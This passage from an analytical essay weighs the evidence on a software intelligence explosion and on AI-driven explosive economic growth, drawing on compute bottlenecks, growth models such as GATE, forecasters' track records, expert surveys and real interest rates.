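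The data don't show which of the two versions is right. Whitfill and Wu had one report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and they applied this ratio to every company in every year. This assumes that the number of near-frontier experiments stayed constant, although that number is the main input in their second calculation. Epoch AI later estimated that 90% of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. The two estimates may count experiments differently, but one puts the ratio of research to training compute at one to three and the other at nine to one, and a gap that large is a reason not to rely on either elasticity.

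Ho and Whitfill tried a compromise in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, setting the elasticity at 1 and giving compute about two-thirds of the weight. They estimated that research compute at AI companies had grown about 3.7-fold a year, staff 2.3-fold and software efficiency threefold. The combined research input therefore grew about as fast as efficiency, which makes *r* close to 1 if all inputs grow together. If only labour can grow, its one-third weight reduces *r* to about 0.3, and each doubling of efficiency takes around five times as long as the last.

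The same two researchers' estimates of *r* imply an explosion in AI progress if they leave out the compute constraint and a quick slowdown if they include it. The constraint matters more here than the uncertainty in the older estimates of *r*.

### Small experiments and large models

Much depends on whether researchers can learn about large models by testing small ones. If an experiment with a thousandth of the compute predicts the result at full size, a company can run a thousand small experiments with the compute needed for one large one. A fixed advantage like this raises the number of useful experiments only once, so it doesn't prevent a bottleneck. AI could avoid the bottleneck if it kept getting better at predicting large results from small tests. Researchers already make some of these predictions successfully by measuring how a model's errors fall as it grows and extending the curve.

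Researchers at Forethought are optimistic for a related reason. Better algorithms have reduced the computing power needed for experiments and training runs in the past, so the same chips could run more and more experiments of a given quality. This works if researchers can keep learning from models at last year's level of ability, but not if each new generation raises questions they can answer only by experimenting on models of that size.

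Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that pre-training algorithms improved about 1.5-fold a year for small models but 2.5-fold for the largest, according to Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Over five years, those rates produce gains of about eightfold and a hundredfold. The transformer, for instance, brings large gains with plenty of training compute but relatively small ones with little.

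Some of what looks like progress in software may therefore have needed growth in compute. If so, estimates of *r*, which come from years when compute grew rapidly, would be too high for a period when it stood still. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with an extreme case, in which better algorithms raise an AI's ability only up to a limit set by the available training compute. Automating research might then produce better algorithms that nobody had enough chips to use.

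They also give a reason why the past may be a weak guide. Companies expected to have more compute every year, so their researchers had much more reason to look for methods that work well at large scale than for methods that work well at a fixed scale. If compute stopped growing, the incentives would change, and millions of AIs doing research might find improvements that people had neglected, though nobody knows how many there are.

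Training time could also become a constraint, because long runs can take three months or more. In the example with *r* at 1.25, each doubling of efficiency takes less than three months after about two years. Developers would then have to either use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training, which leaves less for making the models better, or improve existing models without retraining them from the start. The AI Futures Model now includes a delay for training. This delay would slow an explosion but not necessarily prevent one, since a system that trains twice as efficiently can reach its predecessor's level in half the time.

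### Research tasks that still need people

The simple model also assumes that AI does every part of the research. Until it can, the remaining human work limits the speed. In Davidson's example of ten tasks, automating nine makes research at most ten times as fast.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) separates two effects that *r* combines. Greater efficiency lets a company run more AI researchers on its chips, while greater capability reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. In the paper's model, tasks are complements, so more of one kind of work can't easily make up for a lack of another. If AI can do 90% of the work, running more copies doesn't raise the tenfold limit. Increasing that share to 95% doubles the limit, and increasing it to 97.5% doubles it again.

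Reducing how often a person has to step in helps the feedback loop more than reducing the cost of running AI. The paper deliberately leaves out bottlenecks in training and experiments, so its conditions for an explosion apply only to whether AI thinking can replace human thinking.

AI may also be much better at improving some parts of its own software than others. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of the low-level programs that run calculations on a chip. If these already use 50% of the chip's capacity, no amount of research can more than double their speed. Similarly, if two necessary processes each account for half the cost of training a model, making one of them a hundred times cheaper lowers the total cost only by about half. Cunningham and colleagues expect this unevenness to cause growth spurts, in which progress accelerates for a while and then stalls on whatever AI has not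 learned to improve.

A burst of progress could still be large. The easiest improvements for AI to find are probably those that a computer can check quickly, such as making a model cheaper to run. New architectures are harder, because testing one often means training a very large model to see whether it is better. Cutting the cost of running an AI a hundredfold would change the economics of AI even if its abilities hardly improved.

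### What the companies' data show in 2026

Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure whether the feedback loop is already strong enough for what they call self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that progress would speed up without any growth in compute or human staff. They follow one improvement around the loop, in which better algorithms produce a more capable model, which makes research more productive, which produces better algorithms.

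They measured ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. On past trends, doubling algorithmic efficiency raises the index by about 4.5 points. They also assumed that doubling total research effort doubles efficiency, because both had roughly tripled each year. The loop therefore sustains itself if a 4.5-point gain at least doubles research effort, which means each point must raise effort by at least about 15%.

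The actual gain seems to have been smaller. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain for Claude Mythos Preview, which is about 9% a point when spread over those 16 points. The feedback was therefore "not currently strong enough".

That comparison is very rough, because the 16 points belong to Opus 4.8 and the fourfold gain to a different model, and the staff probably overestimated the gain. More importantly, the fourfold figure describes people's productivity, while research also uses compute. In the table above, four times the labour raises output only about twofold if the elasticity is close to 1. A twofold gain over 16 points is just over 4% a point, less than a third of the threshold.

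An average can also hide a recent increase. Most of the fourfold gain came in the seven months between Anthropic's two staff surveys, the first of which put the gain at only 1.25x. If half of the 16-point rise came in those months, staff productivity grew by about 16% per point, slightly more than the threshold, before adjusting for compute. Cunningham and colleagues agree that the effect is probably increasing, and they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration soon. Their finding is reasonable evidence that the loop was too weak to sustain itself up to mid-2026, but it is little evidence about the next year.

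AI also appears to be doing a rapidly growing share of the work. Chan and colleagues report that AI's share of the code Anthropic approved rose from a few percent in January 2025 to more than 80% in May 2026. They add that by August 2026 AI was doing 26% of the company's research and development with only broad human supervision, up from 1% in March. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute going to AI coding agents rose a hundredfold in six months.

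None of these figures directly measures how much faster research goes. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and for free, and staff moved to the remaining 74%, research would go about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). Having AI write 80% of the code can have a modest effect if researchers spend most of their time deciding what to try or waiting for results. The 26% also warrants some caution because Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of the work AI was leading.

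AI may also be improving at research judgement, one of the tasks people expected to keep longest. Cunningham and colleagues cite a test in which Anthropic compared its models' choices of the next step in a research project with those of its staff. Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the 2025 models. But choosing the next step is easier than choosing a research programme, and Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 still fails some debugging problems that experienced OpenAI researchers can solve.

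Naam's evidence that OpenAI's agents are becoming reliable only slowly is another reason for caution about how much AI can speed up AI research. If a person has to check each result, the research can go only as fast as that person can check, and running more agents gives that person more to check.

METR's later investigation of Anthropic is the best evidence that automation has begun to affect the pace of progress. The AI Futures Project inferred from it that AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold. If staff really had become four times as productive, the equal-weight formula gives a speedup of 1.6- to 2.3-fold across the elasticities in the table. The 1.7-fold estimate is therefore consistent with compute stopping the acceleration soon or never. Research labour would have to rise much further before the data could clearly distinguish these possibilities.

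A software intelligence explosion requires progress to keep accelerating without a growing supply of compute. The acceleration METR found isn't by itself evidence of such a self-sustaining loop, because Anthropic's compute was still growing. Even if that growth didn't cause the acceleration, AI's contribution may have depended on a steady supply of new chips for experiments.

Chan and 21 co-authors, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and senior staff at OpenAI and Anthropic, nevertheless think that an explosion is possible and that governments should prepare for one. They accept that productivity gains have not reached the necessary threshold, and describe the evidence on compute as mixed. They argue for preparing without certainty that *r* is above 1 because, if there is even a moderate chance that progress could become ten times faster in a year and a half, waiting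 for proof would leave very little time to act.

AI companies could already run experiments that would answer much of this question. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving research teams randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much they achieve. Cunningham and colleagues propose running a cheaper version with AI agents instead of people, or asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. They would also like companies to publish how they divide research spending among staff, experiments and running AI systems that do research. They found almost no data on the last category, even though it would have to replace human labour in a software intelligence explosion.

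## Whether automation would make the economy grow explosively

A software intelligence explosion would happen inside a few AI companies. To change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, AI would also have to produce ordinary goods and services. Researchers at Open Philanthropy studied how fast that could happen. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021) defines explosive growth as a rise in world output of more than 30% a year. At 30%, which is about ten times the present rate, output doubles every 2.6 years.

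### Ten thousand years of faster growth

American output per person has grown by about 1.7% a year since 1820, so growth of 30% a year would be a sharp break from that trend. Over a much longer period, however, growth has sped up enormously.

Hanson (2000) described history as a sequence of growth modes, each with its own steady doubling time, and modelled world output over two million years as the sum of several exponentials. A new mode can grow for a long time before anyone notices it. For example, if an old economy doubles every 1,000 years and a new one, starting at a millionth of its size, doubles every 15, the new one is still less than 1% as large after 200 years but overtakes the old one just over a century later. Hanson inferred that the next mode might double output in days or weeks, a prediction he later defended against Yudkowsky. He based it on only a few earlier modes, which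 is very little evidence for a growth rate so far outside experience.

David Roodman, also at Open Philanthropy, fitted one continuous curve instead. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020), he used estimates of world output since 10,000 BCE and found that the growth rate tends to rise with the size of the economy. Leaving out random shocks, the relationship is roughly:

**growth rate = s × output^B**

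Here *s* is a constant. Roodman's paper, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), puts *B* at 0.55. Each doubling of output then makes growth about 1.46 times as fast, so the next doubling takes about two-thirds as long. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into a finite time, as with the accelerating curve in *AI 2027*. Roodman's median date for infinite output is 2047, give or take 16 years.

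Roodman concludes that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of steady growth suggest, and that it could grow far faster or collapse. Output cannot become infinite, and he doesn't claim that it will.

The curve fits the whole record well but recent decades badly. Growth in the nineteenth century was faster than the model would have predicted from earlier data, and growth since 1990 has been slower. On the fitted curve, the world economy should have grown by more than 6% in 2019 and should be growing by about 9% now, three times the actual rate. An earlier curve of this kind failed in the same way. In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues extrapolated world population growth and calculated that the population would become infinite on 13 November 2026. The population growth rate peaked in 1968 and has since halved.

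### How capital could make labour

Davidson's explanation is that a feedback loop drove the acceleration and then broke. For most of history, more output fed more people, more people had more ideas, and better ideas raised output again. Then people in richer countries began to have fewer children, so extra output stopped producing extra workers. AI could restore the loop if companies can build workers as they build machines. A standard equation shows why this matters:

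**output = ideas × capital^α × labour^(1 − α)**

The number α is the weight on capital. If it is 0.3 and the workforce is fixed, doubling the stock of machines raises output by only 23%. If AI and robots can do every job, a company can double its labour too, which doubles output.

Better ideas would then make growth accelerate. In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) use an estimate that doubling research effort eventually raises American productivity by about 25%. In the terms used for software, that is an *r* of 0.32, far too low for research alone to sustain an explosion. But the wider economy can also build more machines and workers. Doubling research effort, machines and workers together multiplies output by 2 × 1.25, or 2.5, and reinvesting the larger output makes the next doubling faster. If shortages of land or other fixed resources cut the gain from doubling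 machines and workers to 1.6-fold, output would only double and growth would no longer accelerate.

Erdil and Besiroglu argue that growth could be explosive even without new ideas. At 2023 hardware prices, an AI running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the middle estimate for the human brain, would cost about $15,000. If it did the work of an average American employee, an economy that invested a fifth of its output could grow by 30% a year. If it needed ten times as much computing power, the economy would have to invest everything it produced.

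### Tasks that resist automation

These calculations assume that AI can replace people everywhere. But some tasks may stay with humans because machines can't do them, because the law requires a person, or because customers want one. People still pay to watch human chess players, although computers play better.

Suppose such tasks take up 10% of working time, nobody can speed them up, and every product needs them in fixed proportion. Output can then rise at most tenfold, as with Davidson's ten research tasks, even if machines do the other 90% of the work at no cost and all the workers move to the remaining tasks.

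The limit is higher if a large supply of automated goods can partly make up for a shortage of the rest. The elasticity of substitution measures how far it can, this time between tasks rather than between compute and researchers. It also matters whether displaced workers can change jobs. For tasks that take up 10% of working time, Erdil and Besiroglu's formulas give:

| Elasticity between tasks | Largest rise in output if workers can change tasks | Largest rise if they cannot | Years of 30% growth needed to reach the first limit |
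|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 10-fold | None | 9 |
| One third | 32-fold | 3-fold | 13 |
| One half | 100-fold | 10-fold | 18 |

A bottleneck of this size would therefore allow about a decade of explosive growth if automation happened fast enough. A tenfold rise over 30 years is growth of only 8% a year.

Steady automation would also make growth fastest near the end. Suppose people start out doing every task, machines take over 1% of the original tasks each year, and the elasticity is one half. Output grows by about 2% a year in the first decade. Growth averages over 30% a year in the five years when the human share falls from 10% to 5%, because the workers freed from each automated task move to a much smaller set of remaining tasks. Erdil and Besiroglu use this pattern to argue that even slow automation ends in explosive growth. It also implies that an economy could automate most of its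 work without a dramatic change in growth.

In *AI and Our Economic Future*, the economist Charles Jones is more cautious. He observes that a desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times as productive. Software makes up about 2% of American GDP. If the elasticity is one half, infinite software would raise output by only about 2%, unless it also took over work that people now do.

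Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, estimate that past growth came mostly from machines taking over tasks from people. On any given task, machines have improved at least three percentage points a year faster than people. If American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, they would have lost 87% of their productivity growth up to 2023, even with existing machines still improving.

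Jones and Tonetti then project automation forward, with weak links in both research and production. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth does not explode until around 2060, when machines take over the last tasks. These dates are rough, because Jones and Tonetti call the paper preliminary and asked ChatGPT's Deep Research to identify the tasks that businesses had automated, a step they describe as "heroic".

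In Jones's fastest scenario, the economy is growing 13% a year by 2040, according to Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post written after one of Jones's talks. The blogger expects growth of at least 30% by then, mainly because he thinks automation will come sooner. Earlier machines took over one narrow task at a time, so history is a poor guide to the speed of automation if AI learns all kinds of office work within a few years. But the last tasks to be automated would probably include physical work, personal services and decisions for which the law holds somebody responsible, and rapid progress at coding is weak evidence of how long those will take.

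### Regulation and slow experiments

Regulation could prevent AI from doing some of those tasks. Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that it would limit growth for decades, because any country that allowed AI would gain enormously. They cite England's attempt to keep its industrial lead by banning skilled workers from emigrating and companies from exporting machinery. Smugglers got workers and machinery out anyway, and Parliament had repealed the bans by the 1840s.

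That precedent is about keeping technology from rival countries, not restricting it at home. Governments could greatly limit growth without banning AI, for example by requiring a person to supervise it in hospitals and courts. If people kept a quarter of all tasks and the elasticity was one third, output could rise at most eightfold. Spread over ten years, that is growth of 23% a year, which is very fast but not explosive by Davidson's definition.

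Physical experiments may hold back research in the same way. A clinical trial takes time however many AIs work on it. If waiting takes up a tenth of a project's time and nobody can shorten it, the same tenfold limit applies. Running more trials at once would help the field as a whole but would not make any single trial finish sooner. These delays weaken the part of the argument that depends on new ideas, but they matter less for an economy that grows by building more workers and machines of kinds it already knows how to make.

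### What drives the GATE model

Epoch AI released GATE, its model of the whole economy, in 2025, and users can run it with their own assumptions. The technical paper, *GATE* (2025), describes three linked parts. The first turns investment in chips and research into effective compute. The second uses some of this compute to train AI, which determines the share of tasks AI can do, and the rest to run "digital workers" on those tasks. The third combines digital workers, people, other capital and natural resources to produce output, some of which pays for more chips and research. An imaginary planner chooses the investments that bring the greatest long-run benefit to consumers.

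Growth in the model accelerates long before full automation. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that growth can exceed 20% a year when AI does 30% of tasks, and that it passes 30% when AI does roughly 50% to 70%. At the model's default elasticity of substitution between tasks, about 0.6, unlimited free labour on 30% of tasks raises the economy's total labour input about 2.5-fold, if people move to the other 70%. If other capital keeps up and resources don't run short, the economy grows about 20% a year if this gain is spread over five years, but only 3% a year if it is spread over thirty.

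The high growth rates therefore depend on how quickly AI takes over tasks, which depends on investment. The planner foresees that automation will pay and starts spending immediately. In the default version, it invests $25 trillion in AI in 2025, which is about a quarter of world output and more than 30 times the $725 billion that four of the largest technology companies planned to spend in 2026. That version also has the world economy growing by 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho call extremely unlikely.

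Three additions were meant to make the model more realistic: uncertainty for investors, developers who capture only part of the benefit of their research, and workers who can't change tasks. With these additions, growth reached 12% when AI did 40% of tasks, and still became explosive around full automation. But uncertainty and uncaptured benefits together lowered initial investment only to about 15% of world output, so the model still leaves out something important about how people invest.

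*GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's post launching the model of that name, recommends using the model's results only as a qualitative guide. The model assumes that enough compute will eventually automate any task, and that AI needs no robots to do physical work. Both assumptions raise its growth estimates, though it also leaves out technological progress unrelated to AI, which lowers them. In a review for Epoch AI, the economist Ben Golub praised the model's treatment of bottlenecks but criticised it for fixing the elasticity of substitution between tasks, since people and AI may come to depend on each other more or less as AI improves. Potlogea and Ho use the model to argue against near-certainty that explosive growth will or won't happen, and it supports that conclusion better than it supports any date.

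### How fast factories could copy themselves

Leaving out robots removes what may be the slowest part of the process. Researchers at Forethought use the term "industrial explosion" for a loop in which AI directs robots and factories to build more robots and factories. Ignoring wear and tear, its speed depends on two quantities:

**growth rate = share of output reinvested × yearly output per dollar of equipment**

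The United States has about $70 trillion of capital and produces about $27 trillion a year, or 39 cents for each dollar of capital. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that if an AI worker cost $15,000, each dollar invested in AI workers and other capital would produce about $1.50 a year. Reinvesting a fifth of that would give growth of 30% a year.

Erdil and Besiroglu mention that an industrial robot system costs around $100,000. Adding that to the cost of every AI worker reduces yearly output per dollar to about 36 cents and growth to about 7%. If mass production cut the robot's price to $20,000, growth would be about 17%. Growth would also be faster if the economy invested more than a fifth of its output, as several East Asian countries have done. An industrial explosion is therefore possible without exotic technology, but it needs cheap robots, very high investment, or both.

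Construction also takes time. If every investment took two years to start producing, growth of 30% would fall to about 20%. China sustained growth of around 10% a year while catching up with richer countries, and reached about 15% in its best years. Erdil and Besiroglu think AI could help an economy double that record. But China could copy existing technology and sell to richer countries, whereas the whole world growing at 30% would have to expand all its suppliers at once.

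### Energy, land and minerals

Some ecological critics within effective altruism object that standard growth models include capital and labour but leave out the energy and minerals the economy runs on. GATE, however, includes a fixed stock of natural resources, and it limits computation by energy supply and by the heat computers release. Roodman also considers a world in which growth damages a resource it depends on, so explosive growth turns into collapse.

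The critics have a stronger case against how such models treat resources. In GATE's equation, other inputs can replace a scarce resource without limit. If energy had a weight of 5% and its supply never grew, a hundredfold increase in every other input would still raise output 79-fold. Each unit of energy would have to support 79 times as much production, which is hard to believe for steelmaking or transport. Energy looks more like one of Jones's weak links, because it is a small share of spending but production can't do without it.

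Limits on energy and land are too distant to prevent explosive growth from starting, but they could end it fairly soon. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that energy use could rise about a thousandfold before it matched the sunlight that reaches the Earth, though elsewhere in the same review they imply ten thousandfold. Cities and other built-up areas cover about 1.5 million of the 100 million square kilometres of habitable land, which leaves room for a 67-fold increase. If resource use rose in step with output, growth of 30% a year would use up the land in 16 years and reach the thousandfold energy limit in 26.

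The rate at which energy supply can grow matters long before the final limit does. If energy supply grows 10% a year and each unit of energy supports 2% more output each year, the economy can grow by about 12% a year. Explosive growth at unchanged efficiency would require the world to double its energy supply every 2.6 years. Data centres already face delays because they have to wait for power plants and transmission lines. Every industry would face the same delays, although robots might shorten some of them.

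Minerals raise the same difficulty. According to UN figures, the world extracted 104 billion tonnes of materials in 2023, up from 22 billion in 1970. Extraction therefore grew by about 3% a year, roughly as fast as the economy. If that relationship held, nine years of 30% annual economic growth would require more than ten times as much extraction. Recycling and a shift towards services could reduce this, but an economy building robots and factories would probably need more material for each dollar of output.

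The critics also point to falling ore grades, which force mines to dig up and crush more rock for each tonne of metal. In Chile's copper mines, energy use rose 46% between 2003 and 2013 while output rose 30%, so the energy used per tonne rose about 12%, or about 1% a year. Better machinery could plausibly offset that increase. Opening new mines fast enough to double supply every two or three years would be much harder.

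## How the forecasts have fared and how independent they are

Nobody can yet check whether the economy will grow explosively, but both forecasters and sceptics have made shorter-range predictions that can now be checked. The results are also relevant to Dettmers's complaint that people in these communities listen mainly to one another.

### The forecasters' record

By the late 1990s Moravec had moved his forecast for human-level machines from 2010 to 2040. Legg's mean of 2028 and Kurzweil's date of 2029 came from similar reasoning about computing power, and neither date has passed yet.

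Cotra has mostly erred in the other direction. After moving her median from about 2050 to 2040 between 2020 and 2022, she made ten predictions in January 2026 about what AI would do that year. In each of five areas she chose one task that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing by December and a harder one with about a 20% chance. She scored them in August on her blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026):

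| Area | Task with an 80% chance | By mid-August | Task with a 20% chance | By mid-August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player with 50 hours' practice at Slay the Spire 2 | Not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Far off |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film from one paragraph | Close | Make a longer film that could pass for a festival entry | Not done |
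| Game design | Make a two-hour visual novel as good as the worst that sell | Probably done | Make a ten-hour text adventure as good as an acclaimed one | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem in the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Disputed |

Cotra concluded that milestones were arriving 30–50% faster than she had expected, but the number reached doesn't show this on its own. Her probabilities add up to five milestones by December, or about three by mid-August if they came evenly through the year. By mid-August, three had clearly or probably been reached, or five if the birthday party and the mathematics paper count.

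Her conclusion therefore rests largely on mathematics, where AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions with proofs or counterexamples that software could verify. She called her prediction about journal papers "beaten in spirit", though others doubted that AI could explain such results well enough to write the paper.

Cotra points out that she chose tasks that were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI. She left much of the scoring to two AI models. One at first counted the four-minute film as done, but the best examples they could find were simpler scenes, such as fish swimming.

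The AI Futures Project also graded its own forecast, *AI 2027*. It first found that AI was progressing at about 65% of the forecast pace, and in August 2026 it raised this estimate to 70–90%. At 75%, the progress that the scenario fits into a year would take sixteen months.

The grade may have risen at least partly because the grading changed, not because events caught up with the forecast. Between the two gradings, the authors dropped their older predictions about mid-2025 test scores and late-2025 computing power, and began estimating AI's effect on research separately for public and internal models. They disclose these changes and say the grade depends on which measures they include and how they combine them.

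Some of their clearest misses were about people and governments. The scenario had the Chinese government merging the country's AI projects by mid-2026. This apparently didn't happen, since they think they would have heard about it. Their largest numerical error was in predicting how prominent AI would be in public opinion. The survey they had chosen showed no change, and they now wonder whether it was the wrong measure. They did better on the technical gap, predicting that the best Chinese models would be about six months behind the best American ones, when the actual gap was about seven months.

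Grades from an outside judge who used measures fixed in advance would be better evidence than the authors' own grades. But even the lower grade of 65% means AI progressed quickly and roughly as the scenario described.

### The sceptics' record

In December 2025, Dettmers suggested in *Why AGI Will Not Happen* that models might hardly improve after Google's Gemini. He called the gains from scaling in 2025 unimpressive.

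Results from 2026 contradict the suggestion of a plateau. No AI system had solved the hardest problem at the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad, but several got perfect scores in July 2026. In August the AI Futures Project put growth in the Epoch Capabilities Index at 15 points a year. Dettmers could attribute some of this progress to better software instead of scale, which would preserve part of his argument about hardware but not the suggestion of a plateau.

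He also thought that small companies, such as the Chinese firms Moonshot AI and Z.ai, might build the best model with far less hardware than the leaders. A seven-month gap suggests that Chinese companies have not overtaken the leaders, but they have stayed close enough to support his view that followers can catch up with fewer resources.

Other sceptics relied on ARC-AGI, a series of puzzles that are easy for people and were once almost impossible for AI models. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored about 5% on the first version in 2024, but the company's o3 model reached 75.7% that December, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). The low scores showed a real weakness, but they were poor evidence that it would last.

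*AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, an EA Forum post from November 2025, puts the chance of AGI by the end of 2032 at less than 0.1%. Its author asked why language models had never produced a correct and novel idea in any academic field. The mathematical results on Cotra's list are examples of such ideas in mathematics.

The post's main argument is that AI learns too slowly. After studying human games, AlphaStar played the equivalent of 60,000 years of StarCraft to reach the top level. Even on generous assumptions, a professional player needs only 23 years, so people learn the game more than 2,500 times faster. The author thinks that most jobs keep changing and never supply enough data for AI to learn them at this rate.

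The evidence from 2026 is mixed. In June Claude Fable finished a Pokémon game in about 50 hours without special training for it, which Cotra thinks is not far from a ten-year-old's time. But models have probably read many guides to Pokémon, which is old, and have to learn more by playing in a new game like Slay the Spire 2. AI agents using software built for Slay the Spire 2 won six of ten runs at the easiest level and none of 21 at a level two steps harder. This failure fits the post's argument, though the agents probably had less practice than Cotra's human player.

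### Claims that nobody can score yet

All the main dates forecast for AGI are still in the future, and Dettmers's claim that it will never happen can never be confirmed. The forum post also predicts that AI companies' valuations will crash, but gives no date.

Suppose one person gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2032 and another gives it 0.1%. If AGI has not arrived by then, the sceptic will have given the actual outcome about twice as much probability as the other forecaster did. If it has arrived, the other forecaster will have given that outcome 500 times as much probability as the sceptic did. A single missed deadline should therefore change our opinion of these forecasters only modestly, while arrival by 2032 would almost completely discredit the sceptic. For the same reason, it takes much stronger evidence to justify a forecast of 0.1% than one of 10%.

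### Surveys and forecasting platforms

People outside these communities generally expect AGI later. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting, surveyed a panel of experts in April and May 2026 for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). It defined AGI as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree that AGI existed before 2100. Assuming it did, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting other events.

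These dates assume that AGI will arrive, so they are earlier than unconditional forecasts would be. An expert who gives AGI an 80% chance of arriving this century, and a 50% chance of arriving by 2050 if it does, gives it only a 40% chance of arriving by 2050 overall.

AI Impacts, where Kokotajlo once worked, surveys people who have published at major AI conferences. Its first two surveys gave medians of about 2060 for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people. In the 2023 survey, with 2,778 respondents, the median fell to 2047. Respondents asked instead about automating every occupation gave a median of 2116. An occupation is largely a set of tasks, so a difference of almost seventy years suggests that many respondents did not have a firm forecast.

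Economists tend to expect human-level AI even later. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) cites a survey in which the median date was before 2050 among AI researchers and after 2070 among economists.

In July 2026, by contrast, the median forecast on Metaculus for the first general AI system was October 2032. The question's definition of such a system even includes a physical task, assembling a model car. Anyone can forecast on Metaculus, including the rationalists and effective altruists whose forecasts it might be used to check.

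The outsiders' later dates deserve less weight because their shorter-range forecasts have been weak. The Forecasting Research Institute says recent test results suggest that its median expert substantially underestimates progress. The experts could still be right about 2050 if the last obstacles are much harder than the tests, but their record gives no special reason to prefer that date.

### What interest rates can show

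Bond prices reflect the views of investors, who mostly have no connection to these communities and lose money when they are wrong. In an essay for the EA Forum, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *AGI and the EMH*, argue that long-term real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, would be high if investors expected transformative AI soon. (The EMH is the efficient market hypothesis, which holds that prices already reflect all public information.)

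People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, and people who expect to be dead have none. In both cases less money is available to lend, so borrowers have to pay more for it. The standard equation is:

**r = ρ + σ × g**

Here *r* is the real interest rate and *g* is expected growth. The discount ρ covers impatience and the chance of dying, and σ measures how strongly people prefer steady consumption over time. If ρ is 1% and σ is 1, growth of 2% gives an interest rate of 3%, and growth of 30% gives 31%. Extinction risk raises ρ. A lender who thinks there is a 50% chance that everyone will die within a year would have to charge 100% interest to expect to break even.

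Chow and colleagues put probabilities based on Cotra's 2022 forecast into a fuller version of this model. They gave transformative AI a 2% chance of arriving each year until 2030, rising to 4% a year after 2036. They assumed that if it arrived, it would have a 15% chance of killing everyone and would otherwise raise growth to 30%. The resulting 30-year interest rate was 5.9%, compared with 2.8% if transformative AI was impossible. A 50% chance by 2032 would have added 6.5 percentage points to the rate.

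The actual American rate at the end of 2022 was 1.6%. Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely for decades or investors were badly wrong. If investors were wrong, anyone who realized this could profit by betting against long-term government bonds, as Christiano had said he was doing.

People who expect a sudden AI takeover can object that the bet pays only if investors change their minds while everyone is still alive. Chow and colleagues answer that they should at least borrow more today, since they don't expect to repay all of it.

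One objection to the theory is that if only a small elite gained from AI, most people would still want to save. Chow and colleagues reply that interest rates depend most on the wealthiest people, who would be that elite. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, calculates that unequal gains could even raise rates, because households would compete for the wealth that determined their share of AI's labour.

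Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". If AI gives people more of what they already buy, an extra dollar will matter less to them later. But if it produces something new and extremely valuable, such as a treatment that adds decades of healthy life, they may save more now to afford it. Uncertainty could also lower rates, because people who don't know whether AI will make them richer or poorer may save as a precaution.

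In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) tested how investors respond to AI news by examining US bond yields around 30 major model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. The declines were concentrated around releases after which Metaculus forecasters moved their date for AGI earlier.

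This is the opposite of what the simple theory predicts for good news about AI. In their version of the model, with σ at 2, the average release either reduced expected annual growth by about 0.05 percentage points or made extinction or limitless abundance slightly less likely. But other explanations don't require pessimism about growth. The gains might go to wealthy people who save much of their income. Kung and Paron's *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* offers some support for another explanation, that growth from AI would improve the government's finances and so make its bonds safer. A follow-up study, *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), found that yields fell only around releases of closed models, and rose when developers released models for anyone to download. Investors evidently respond to AI, but nobody has shown which beliefs explain their response.

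Real rates have also risen since 2022. The 30-year rate reached 3.05% in July 2026, the highest since the American government reintroduced inflation-linked bonds of that length in 2010, according to Real Investment Advice's *Three Percent Real TIPS Yields Boring But Valuable* (2026). In the model Chow and colleagues used, a 20% chance of transformative AI by 2043 adds 1.1 percentage points to real rates, and a 45% chance adds about three. If AI caused the whole 1.45-point rise, the implied chance of transformative AI by 2043 would be roughly 25%.

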